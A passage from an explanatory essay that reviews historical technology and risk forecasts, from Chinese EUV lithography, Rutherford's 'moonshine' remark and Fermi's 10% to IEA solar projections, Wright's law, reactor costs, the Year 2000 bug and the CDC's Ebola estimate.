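Chang's worry about talent has some support too. Yeh said that TSMC was short of workers and had trouble getting visas for staff from abroad. The factory also depends on Taiwan for advanced packaging, which connects finished chips to one another and to the rest of a device. It sends some of its AI chips back there because most of TSMC's capacity for this step is still in Taiwan.

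TSMC has since committed far more money than the subsidies Chang thought inadequate. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, reports that TSMC added $100 billion to an earlier commitment of $165 billion and now plans 12 factories in Arizona, and that investors fear lower profits. The investment supports Chang's view that the project would be very expensive, but counts against his view that it would be futile, at least if he meant that no company could run an advanced American factory at a profit. Nobody has yet shown that America can make chips as cheaply as Taiwan or in comparable volume. The second Arizona factory, which should start mass production in the second half of 2027, will provide more evidence about volume.

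### Chinese lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto a wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips efficiently. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, and since 2018 the United States has pressed the Dutch government to block such sales.

In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years". Later accounts differ on what he thought would take so long, which matters for judging his forecast. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* says he meant developing EUV technology. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, says he meant reaching a working prototype.

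If Jacobs is right, Fouquet's forecast was probably false when he made it. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. According to Jacobs's summary, the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines to build one that filled almost an entire factory floor. It generated EUV light but had made no working chips. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither Huawei, which coordinates the project, nor the Chinese ministries responded to Reuters.

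If Fouquet meant a machine that chipmakers could use, his forecast is still open. The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* reports that even 2030 would be earlier than many outside analysts had predicted. The optics are a major obstacle. ASML's machines use mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss that take months to make and align, and Chinese institutes have not matched their precision.

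News reports have sometimes confused these stages. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* says the Shenzhen machine "can produce advanced semiconductors", but Jacobs says it had not produced a working chip. Even after making one, the machine would be far from volume production at a competitive cost, which requires running reliably for months and processing many wafers an hour with few defects.

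A second Chinese project shows how large the remaining gap may be. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, only one part of a lithography machine, which it claims produces 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* notes that ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, and that even its earlier sources of 125 to 150 watts were too weak for high-volume manufacturing. Langdao did not turn the device on at the exhibition, and it may have measured the power at a point where the reading is higher.

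On paper, its output is similar to that of some Western and Japanese sources from the late 2000s and early 2010s. Established toolmakers needed most of a decade to get from there to 250 watts. China might be faster, because it knows that the method works and can study ASML's machines. But Taiwan and Korea had foreign companies willing to teach them, while China has to rely on former employees and second-hand parts.

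Langdao promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says China announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has since begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are a generation behind EUV. Ahn and Li could both be right, because China can produce such machines before chipmakers rely on them for mass production.

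### Why the Chinese case matters for export controls

The United States restricts China's access to chipmaking machines to keep China at least one generation behind, partly because developers train and run AI systems on large numbers of advanced chips. The controls are meant to delay China, so their value depends on how long it would need to replace what it can't import. If officials expect that to take fifteen years and it takes five, they will overestimate the advantage they have gained. But if they treat a prototype as proof that the controls have already failed, they may give up restrictions that still limit how many chips China can make.

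Volume and cost matter more than the date of the first working chip. A few successful chips from Shenzhen in 2028 would prove wrong anyone who called the task impossible, but they would not be enough to supply a data centre. A forecast about EUV machines is only part of a forecast about Chinese AI chips, because chipmakers can also use DUV machines to make finer features by exposing the same layer several times, although this is slower and more expensive.

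The controls may also change the outcome that officials are trying to predict. ASML's finance chief has argued that further American restrictions under the proposed MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools. He has a commercial reason to say so, since ASML sells machines to China, but the argument is plausible because Chinese companies have less reason to develop a replacement for a machine they can buy. But if they could buy ASML's best machines, they could make better chips immediately. The Shenzhen prototype alone can't show whether the controls have slowed China down or sped it up.

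Chinese announcements need similar caution. Ahn suspects they are partly meant to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results and can attract more money by publicising prototypes.

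## Forecasts of atomic and solar power

Skeptics of Taiwan and Korea doubted that one country could do what others already did. Atomic power had no precedent in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed the idea of drawing useful power from it. He was proved wrong within ten years. Officials then expected far more from atomic power than it delivered, while forecasters have mostly expected too little from solar power.

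### What Rutherford's "moonshine" rested on

Rutherford spoke at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the next day's report in The Times. According to the report, he said that a proton fired at an atom could release much more energy than it carried, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He called the method "very poor and inefficient" and said that people who hoped to get power from atoms were "talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature signed only "A. F.", uses the phrase "the merest moonshine".

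Newspapers soon left out the reasoning about averages. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported in New Zealand, under the words "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Today in Science History, a quotations website, lists a New York headline that called an atom-powered world absurd.

Rutherford was discussing a new machine, built by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, that accelerated protons to 700,000 electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles) to split lithium atoms. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 24 times the proton's energy, so the process would have roughly broken even if one proton in 25 had split an atom. But only one in many millions did, because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and the energy of the other protons was wasted. Rutherford was right about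 this process, and nobody has built a power station that uses it.

Rutherford did not know that some heavy atoms, when hit by a neutron, break into two large pieces and release more neutrons, a process physicists call fission. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and Nature's account of Rutherford's lecture describes it as "a very powerful weapon of research". Neutrons have no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. But in every reaction known in 1933, the experimenter had to supply each new particle from outside, whereas the neutrons released by fission can start further reactions.

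Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over *n* generations, the number of fissions is multiplied by *k*ⁿ. A *k* of 0.99 reduces the reaction to about 0.004% of its starting level after a thousand generations, while a *k* of 1.01 multiplies it by about 21,000. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* puts the average yield at about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so more than half of them can be lost with *k* still at 1.

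Controlling the reaction depends on a second fact that nobody could have known in 1933. Fission chains can go through thousands of generations a second, too fast for an operator to respond, but slightly less than 1% of the neutrons appear only after about ten seconds. If *k* stays below about 1.01, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough to control. Even a physicist who had guessed correctly that fission existed could therefore not have been sure that it would make a usable power source.

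According to Invention & Technology, Rutherford limited his claim to the methods then available and to "our present knowledge". Neither Nature's report nor the passage from The Times includes that limit. If he did set it, his remark was a correct conditional projection. If he didn't, he stretched a sound argument against one method to cover every method, which is a common way for impossibility claims to fail. Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein also doubted that anyone could release nuclear energy in a controlled way.

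The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford didn't believe his own public statements. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might make nuclear energy available and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace.

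Such a fear gives Rutherford a motive to mislead but doesn't show that he did. An honest sceptic could have made his argument about protons, so the public record looks much the same whether or not Jenkin is right. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is poor evidence of Rutherford's judgement as a forecaster, because it was not his real forecast. It would still have misled anyone who relied on it, and people who use expert statements as evidence usually can't tell what the experts say in private.

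### Szilard's search for a chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction that same month while crossing a London street. In 1934 he described the idea in a secret British patent. The reaction he had in mind used beryllium, and it didn't work. The story now appears in arguments about AI, for example in "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

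Szilard had the right principle but knew of no element it would work with. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes looking for elements that behaved oddly when neutrons hit them. The last was indium, which he studied for two weeks in Rochester, New York. He found an ordinary explanation for its behaviour and gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, and asked it to withdraw the application because he couldn't make the process work.

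That same month in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is far lighter than a uranium atom, so the uranium must have split. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch published this explanation early in 1939. Szilard, the most committed optimist in the field, had lost faith only weeks before his friend Eugene Wigner told him in January of the discovery that vindicated him. He saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons, and on 26 January he sent the Admiralty a telegram to cancel his letter.

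Physicists could easily have discovered nuclear fission before 1938. Enrico Fermi, then in Rome, bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and got results that he couldn't explain. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the atoms might be breaking apart, but Fermi found her theories too speculative. He had also wrapped his samples in aluminium foil to block the particles that uranium gives off naturally, and the foil stopped the fission fragments too. A forecaster who understood all the physics known in 1933 could not have predicted whether someone would find fission in 1935, 1938 or 1950.

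### Fermi's 10%

By January 1939, Fermi was at Columbia University in New York, and Szilard had moved to the city too. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any work on chain reactions secret from Germany, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's, to pass this on. As Szilard remembered it, Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", so he and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it.

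The only source for this conversation is Szilard, who told the story years later, and it reflects well on him. If his account is accurate, Fermi gave a 10% chance to something that then happened, which earns a poor Brier score of 0.81. Szilard had told Rabi that neutrons were "very likely". If that meant 90%, the outcome was nine times as probable under Szilard's forecast as under Fermi's. But one event can't refute Fermi's forecast or establish that Szilard was the better forecaster, and Szilard had been wrong about beryllium.

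Szilard thought that both men wanted to be conservative and that their real disagreement was over what that meant. To Fermi it meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed that the probability was 10% and still disagreed about secrecy, because what to do about a risk depends on the damage as well as the probability.

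The first part of Fermi's forecast was cheap to test. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England to make a source of slow neutrons. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn placed uranium beside it and looked for fast neutrons, which could come only from fission. They detected the fast neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi had independently set up an experiment, which gave the same result once he borrowed Szilard's source.

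Then the two men and their colleague Herbert Anderson became too optimistic. They measured a mixture of uranium and water, found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them that it wouldn't, because the water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less water the uranium would absorb more. In July Szilard calculated that graphite would work better than water.

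American officials took little interest at first. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, wrote to the US Navy in March 1939 about a possible uranium explosive but added that he thought "the probabilities are against this". The Navy decided not to pay for research. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August, which Szilard drafted, led to a committee and $6,000 in funding. The US government did not commit to seriously exploring a bomb until October 1941.

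Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Less than four years earlier he had put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, but by that day he was so sure of the result that he stopped the experiment for lunch. He had changed his mind as fast as the measurements came in, as a good forecaster should. The war also did a lot to bring the date forward, since without it the money might have come much later.

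### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, safe high-speed travel and much longer lives. People have quoted the line against the nuclear industry ever since.

Some of the industry's defenders answer that Strauss was talking about fusion, in which light atoms join together, rather than fission. Strauss did support a secret AEC fusion programme. But Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no sign in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion, and that the rest of the speech dealt with fission. A few days after the speech, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked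 Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles". He answered that the day might be "close at hand". But when he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he described it as a very long-range prospect. Wellock's evidence is strong, and the fusion defence looks like a later attempt to excuse the forecast.

Wellock agrees with the defenders that Strauss spoke only for himself. Strauss told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, but that he would make a few personally. The electricity industry objected to the phrase at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel saves the customer only that fifth, and the rest still has to cover the power station and the wires.

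Arjun Makhijani, a critic of nuclear power, writes that several government and corporate studies had already contradicted the idea of cheap atomic electricity before 1954. He quotes C. G. Suits, the director of research at General Electric, who said in 1951 that it would be "expensive power, not cheap power". Makhijani accuses the government of deliberate propaganda, while Wellock, working from Strauss's papers, suggests that Strauss got carried away. Both writers agree that the specialists who had calculated the costs did not expect atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", so the phrase is a poor example of a mistaken expert forecast.

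### A thousand reactors by 2000

The AEC's own forecasts are a better example because they were official and had numbers and dates. In a 1962 report to President Kennedy, the AEC expected nuclear plants to generate about half of American electricity by the end of the century. In the early 1970s it forecast around 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 2000 the country had 104 reactors, which supplied about 20% of its electricity.

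The 1970s forecast was the worse of the two, although the AEC had ten more years of experience by then. Utilities had ordered many reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the AEC based its forecast for the next thirty years on that boom. Utilities later cancelled more than 100 of their orders.

Much of the error in forecasts of nuclear power came from overestimating electricity demand. American demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years. At that rate, demand in 2000 would have been about six times its 1973 level, but it only roughly doubled. The country would therefore have needed far fewer power stations of any kind, even if every other assumption about reactors had been right. High interest rates and rising construction costs then made nuclear plants a bad choice for meeting much of the remaining demand.

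### Solar forecasts that were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member states on energy, has made the opposite error about solar panels. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the IEA projected 244 GW by 2030. *Sun Machines*, a 2024 essay in The Economist, reports that the world passed that figure in 2016 and that capacity reached 1,419 GW in 2023. Capacity grew by an average of about 34% a year from 2009 to 2023, compared with the 12% or so that the IEA's projection implied.

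The IEA repeated the error for more than a decade, which is stronger evidence than a single bad forecast. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew a well-known chart of the forecasts in its successive *World Energy Outlook* reports. In each edition, the main scenario showed yearly solar installations levelling off at about their current rate. Installations kept rising, and the next edition showed them levelling off at the new, higher rate.

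The IEA has replied that these scenarios are conditional projections, not forecasts. They were based on policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments later adopted stronger ones. This is a fair defence of any single edition but a weaker one of the whole series, because modellers who see policy turn out stronger than they assumed year after year could start to allow for it.

The IEA also publishes shorter-range reports that it does call forecasts, and these were too low as well. In 2019 it expected renewable capacity to grow by 1,200 GW by 2024, with solar making up almost 60% of that, or about 700 GW. Solar capacity grew by nearly twice that.

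Greenpeace did better in 2009 with a scenario of 921 GW by 2030, though that was still too low. Many groups published energy scenarios around that time, and people remember this one because it came closest, so it doesn't show that campaigners forecast better than agencies.

### Wright's law

Forecasts of solar costs were also too pessimistic, although a simple rule would have done better. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. In its general form, Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far:

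*C* = *C*₀ (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost at cumulative output *x*₀, and *C* is the cost at cumulative output *x*. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, *b* is about 0.32. The cost is then 80% of its original level after one doubling, 64% after two, and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) after ten, when cumulative output is 1,024 times what it was.

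The law doesn't specify when costs will fall. An industry whose cumulative output grows by 30% a year doubles that output every 2.6 years, or ten times in about 26 years. If yearly production stays flat, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A forecaster who wrongly expects solar installations to level off will therefore expect costs to fall slowly, and that expectation will seem to confirm that few people will buy panels.

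Solar modules have followed the law well. According to Our World in Data, a research website, their inflation-adjusted price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew about two-million-fold, or 21 doublings. The site's fitted line gives a fall of about 20% per doubling, but small errors in that rate compound. A fall of exactly 20% per doubling would have brought the 2019 price to about $1, more than twice the actual figure. The average fall between the first and last years was closer to 24% per doubling.

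It is less clear that production causes the fall in cost. Gordon Moore's observation about chips suggests a rival rule, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. When output grows at a steady rate, both rules fit the data equally well. The difference matters to a government considering subsidies for solar panels, because the extra panels would make later ones cheaper only under Wright's law.

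### Experts compared with trend models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts against such rules in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, published in PNAS. An expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists estimate a range for a quantity, usually with a middle value and low and high bounds. They gathered past elicitations on six energy technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear power. They also made forecasts starting from various past years, using statistical versions of Wright's law and Moore's law, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

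The models' forecasts were more accurate overall than the experts', but both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a shift towards clean technology by governments and markets across the energy sector. For costs in 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models produced, which is worrying because experts' earlier forecasts had missed.

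This is good evidence that specialists in energy technology should look at the trend before they make a numerical forecast. It is weaker evidence about experts in general, because all six technologies shared the same decade and many of the same policies, so the misses were not independent.

Models can also be worse than a trend line if modellers build pessimism into them. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Over the ten years, costs fell by about four fifths, compared with about a quarter under the average projection. The modellers were wrong to override a trend that had held for decades, often by setting limits on how cheap solar could get or how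 fast it could grow.

By the mid-2020s solar power was among the cheapest sources of new electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost from large solar plants completed in 2024 at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90% less than in 2010. In 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt. If the price had fallen 20% with each doubling of cumulative production since 2019, it would have been over 20 cents. Wright's law describes costs, but the data are usually prices. The extra drop in price may not last, because the manufacturers had built too many factories and were losing money.

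The IEA has raised its forecasts a great deal. In October 2025 it expected the world to add about 4,600 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, with solar providing almost 80%. That is roughly 600 GW of solar a year, close to what the world was already installing, so the IEA was again forecasting little growth in annual installations. This time there are specific reasons to expect that. China ended guaranteed prices for new solar projects in 2025, and the United States cut its tax credits. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast late that year that installations would dip in 2026. The IEA's record is a reason to suspect that its figure is too low, but it doesn't show that these obstacles are unimportant.

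### When the trend breaks: the cost of reactors

A forecaster who assumed that experience always lowers costs would have been wrong about nuclear construction. If costs had fallen 20% with each doubling of the number of reactors built, the hundredth American reactor, between six and seven doublings after the first, would have cost less than a quarter as much. Instead, later reactors cost several times as much as early ones, even after adjusting for inflation. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) examined 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 and found that their actual costs averaged about three times the original estimates.

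France had better conditions for learning because one state-owned utility built many similar reactors in a row. But Arnulf Grubler (2010) found in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that construction costs more than tripled in real terms between the first reactors and the last. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), using later figures from the national auditor, found a much smaller rise, but nothing like the fall in the cost of solar panels. The most recent American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, were supposed to cost about $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion and opened about seven years late.

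Factories make solar panels by the million, so a manufacturer can try a change, see the result within weeks and use what it learns in the next batch. Builders assemble a reactor on site over many years, often with a new design and a new workforce, and regulators may change the rules during construction. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes most of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Stricter safety rules explain only part of the rise.

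Wright's law can accommodate rising costs, since *b* can be negative. A forecaster in 1980 who fitted the formula to American reactors would have correctly predicted that they would get more expensive. The mistake was to apply the learning rate of aeroplanes or solar panels to reactors. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found, however, that costs in South Korea fell as the country built more reactors to standard designs. Companies that want to make small reactors in factories hope to cut costs with experience, as solar manufacturers did, but they have built too few for anyone to estimate a learning rate.

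## Warnings that may have defeated themselves: the Year 2000 bug and Ebola

A warning can defeat itself, because people may act on it in time to prevent the harm. By contrast, an agency that underestimates how many solar panels will be installed rarely stops anyone from installing them.

In the late 1990s, computer specialists warned that a fault in the way programs stored dates would cause widespread failures around 1 January 2000. In September 2014, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January. Both dangers drew a large response, and the outcomes were far milder than the warnings. Officials gave the response much of the credit, but the evidence only partly supports them.

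### The two-digit year

Early programmers saved scarce storage space by writing years with two digits. A program that stores 1999 as 99 stores 2000 as 00, which it may treat as 1900. To find the age of someone born in 1965, it subtracts 65 from the two-digit current year. In 1999 that gives 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it gives 00 − 65 = −65. The program might then stop, reject the record or carry on with a wrong figure.

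People also worried about "embedded systems", the chips inside equipment such as lifts and air navigation systems, which were hard to reprogram. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) describes predictions that ranged from severe economic damage to the end of the world as we know it. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in newspaper columns before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. By late 1999, governments were announcing that repairs had largely solved the problem and that they expected only minor disruption. This last forecast was right, but people dispute what would have happened without the repairs.

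The repairs cost as much as US$500 billion worldwide. The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion, but Quiggin suspects this is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most organisations and budgeted only about A$530 million for its own systems.

Very little failed. An hour into the new year in New Zealand and Australia, the worst reported fault was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. A few failures elsewhere were more serious. The US military could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a screening test for Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until May.

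Some defenders of the repair programmes predicted more trouble later in 2000. One listed sixteen critical dates, including 29 February, which a badly written program might miss by not recognising 2000 as a leap year. Those dates passed quietly too, and within months governments closed programmes they had planned to run for years.

### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin's main argument is that if the repairs had prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing about the bug, yet none of these places had serious failures.

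American small businesses are a second comparison group. Surveys before the date suggested that many of the more than 23 million were not ready, but few reported any trouble afterwards. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, argued that companies don't report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had such faults, and the public had heard of almost none of them.

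That reply shows that the bug was real and common, but it also supports Quiggin's view that most organisations could have waited for a program to fail and then repaired it, except in a few critical systems. The Sheffield error shows another limit to this policy, because people can fix a failure only once they notice it. Small firms are also an imperfect guide to large ones, because a shop that runs a standard accounting package has much less to repair than a bank with millions of lines of its own code.

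Officials said that Italy and Eastern Europe had few computer problems at the new year because they had benefited from work done elsewhere. Another common explanation was that they used fewer computers. Quiggin calls that explanation absurd for a country like Italy, and adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on old machines and programs.

The argument about shared repairs is stronger. When a software company corrected an operating system or a payroll package, customers everywhere could use the corrected version, even if they had never heard of the bug. Quiggin answers that this contradicts the official advice that every organisation had to check its own systems in detail. He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy and save its money. A small country could have done so, but somebody had to repair the shared software first.

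The comparison with Italy therefore measures only what thorough local checking added after others had fixed the common software and Italians had worked on some critical systems. It suggests the checking added little, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything. Quiggin claims that most of the money was wasted, though he accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems.

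Some evidence was also available before 1 January 2000, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999 and their software had to handle the new dates early. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm and sold advice on the problem, estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later in 2000. On those figures, there would be just under two failures from January onwards for each one in 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin argued that the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

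Zero was the best single forecast, but a few failures were still possible. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, and they were independent, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. An expected three in 1999 would imply between five and six afterwards. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with a handful of serious failures in 2000, but not with hundreds. It was weaker evidence of what would have happened without repairs, because many organisations had already made them.

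The Australian Treasury had been calmer all along. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers. But few managers had a reason to take this view, because a manager who spent too much on repairs could credit them for the quiet new year, while one who waited risked blame, and possibly a lawsuit, if anything broke.

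By 6 January 2000, the New Zealand columnist Rankin (2000) was already defending the Y2K spending in *Rankin On Thursday* against people who said the bug had never existed. Australia's 17-page final report did not try to compare costs with benefits. Quiggin looks back after 25 years in *Y2K* and finds that hardly anyone on either side has changed their mind.

### The CDC's estimate for Ebola

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it. Guinea reported 49 cases in March 2014, and by the end of August the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

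The CDC's estimate comes from Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, who built a model in a spreadsheet. They assumed that a patient at home without effective isolation infects 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in total. A patient in hospital infects 0.12, and a patient at home with precautions, including a safe burial if necessary, infects 0.18. In late August about 10% of Liberian patients were in hospital and 8% were at home with precautions, so the average number of people infected by each patient was

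0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

Growth continues only while this average is above 1. On these figures, isolating about half of all patients would have stopped the growth. Meltzer and colleagues recommended isolating 70%, which would have reduced the average to about 0.65.

At the time, reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. If that continued "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, nearly all of them in Liberia.

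Meltzer and colleagues multiplied their figure of 550,000 cases by 2.5 to get 1.4 million, because they thought health workers were missing many cases. They based this factor on the number of hospital beds that Ebola patients occupied in Liberia on 28 August, which the model implied was 143 and experts estimated was 320. This single comparison added more than 800,000 cases to the published figure. The result implied that Ebola would infect about a third of Liberia's 4.3 million people.

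The estimate was conditional, and Meltzer and colleagues expected its condition to fail. They wrote that governments had recently promised more help, and that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as it arrived. They also suggested that it might be better not to project more than about three months ahead, although 20 January was almost five months after their last data. Their short-range estimates were good, falling within 9% of the reported cases in both countries for dates about two weeks after those data.

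CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) repeated the condition for the public. In the press, Sheridan (2014) opened with the figure of 1.4 million and called it a worst-case scenario, but it assumed only that the trend at the time would continue, with a correction for missing cases. The outcome would have been worse if the trend had accelerated.

The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths. The figure of 1.4 million was an estimate of all cases, including unreported ones, so it is fairer to compare reported cases with the uncorrected projection. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) makes that comparison for 27 December 2014. The model had projected about 226,000 cases in Liberia by then, 28 times the 8,012 reported. It had projected about 7,600 in Sierra Leone, fewer than the 9,409 reported, so the overestimate came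 entirely from Liberia.

### How doubling times multiply

A projection of steady doubling is very sensitive to the doubling time. If *N*₀ is the number of cases now and *T* is the doubling time in days, the number after *t* days is

*N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

A forecaster can fit the past few weeks of cases very well and still have almost no idea of the total four months later, because the total depends so heavily on how fast cases double. If an outbreak starts at 8,000 cases, roughly what the model projected for the end of September, and doubles every 20 days, it doubles six times in 120 days and reaches 512,000. If it doubles every 40 days, it reaches only 64,000. Even the range that Meltzer and colleagues gave for Liberia, 15 to 20 days, leads to totals that differ by a factor of four over the same period.

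### Why Liberia had so few cases

The correction for missing cases explains almost none of the gap, because the projection was 28 times too high even without it. The CDC later reduced the correction factor from 2.5 to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, partly because health workers were recording more of the cases.

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the improvement largely to more patients in hospital, community care centres, effective isolation at home and safe burials. This is plausible, because all these measures reduce contact with infectious patients and bodies. But CDC took part in the response, and it does not estimate what each measure achieved.

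The timing casts doubt on the idea that the CDC's warning or American aid stopped the epidemic's growth in Liberia. Weekly cases there peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the CDC published its estimate on 23 September. New infections must have stopped growing even earlier, since symptoms take about six days on average to appear and cases take further time to enter the statistics. The treatment units that American soldiers built in Liberia began opening only in November. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) reported some evidence of slowing growth in Liberia by October.

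Meltzer and colleagues also projected what would happen if Liberia started moving patients into treatment units on 23 September and had 70% of them there by late December. In that scenario the epidemic still peaked at 1,335 new cases a day. The real peak was about 86 a day, so even the projection that assumed a strong response was more than 15 times too high.

They also described a scenario in which Liberians began to isolate more patients on 24 August, many of them at home. In the model, the average number of people each patient infected would then fall below 1 in late September, which is close to what happened. The model could therefore roughly reproduce the real epidemic, but only if people had changed their behaviour about a month before the CDC published its warning. Liberians had good reason to do so, as they could see people around them dying. Liberian health workers and aid groups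 were also already at work.

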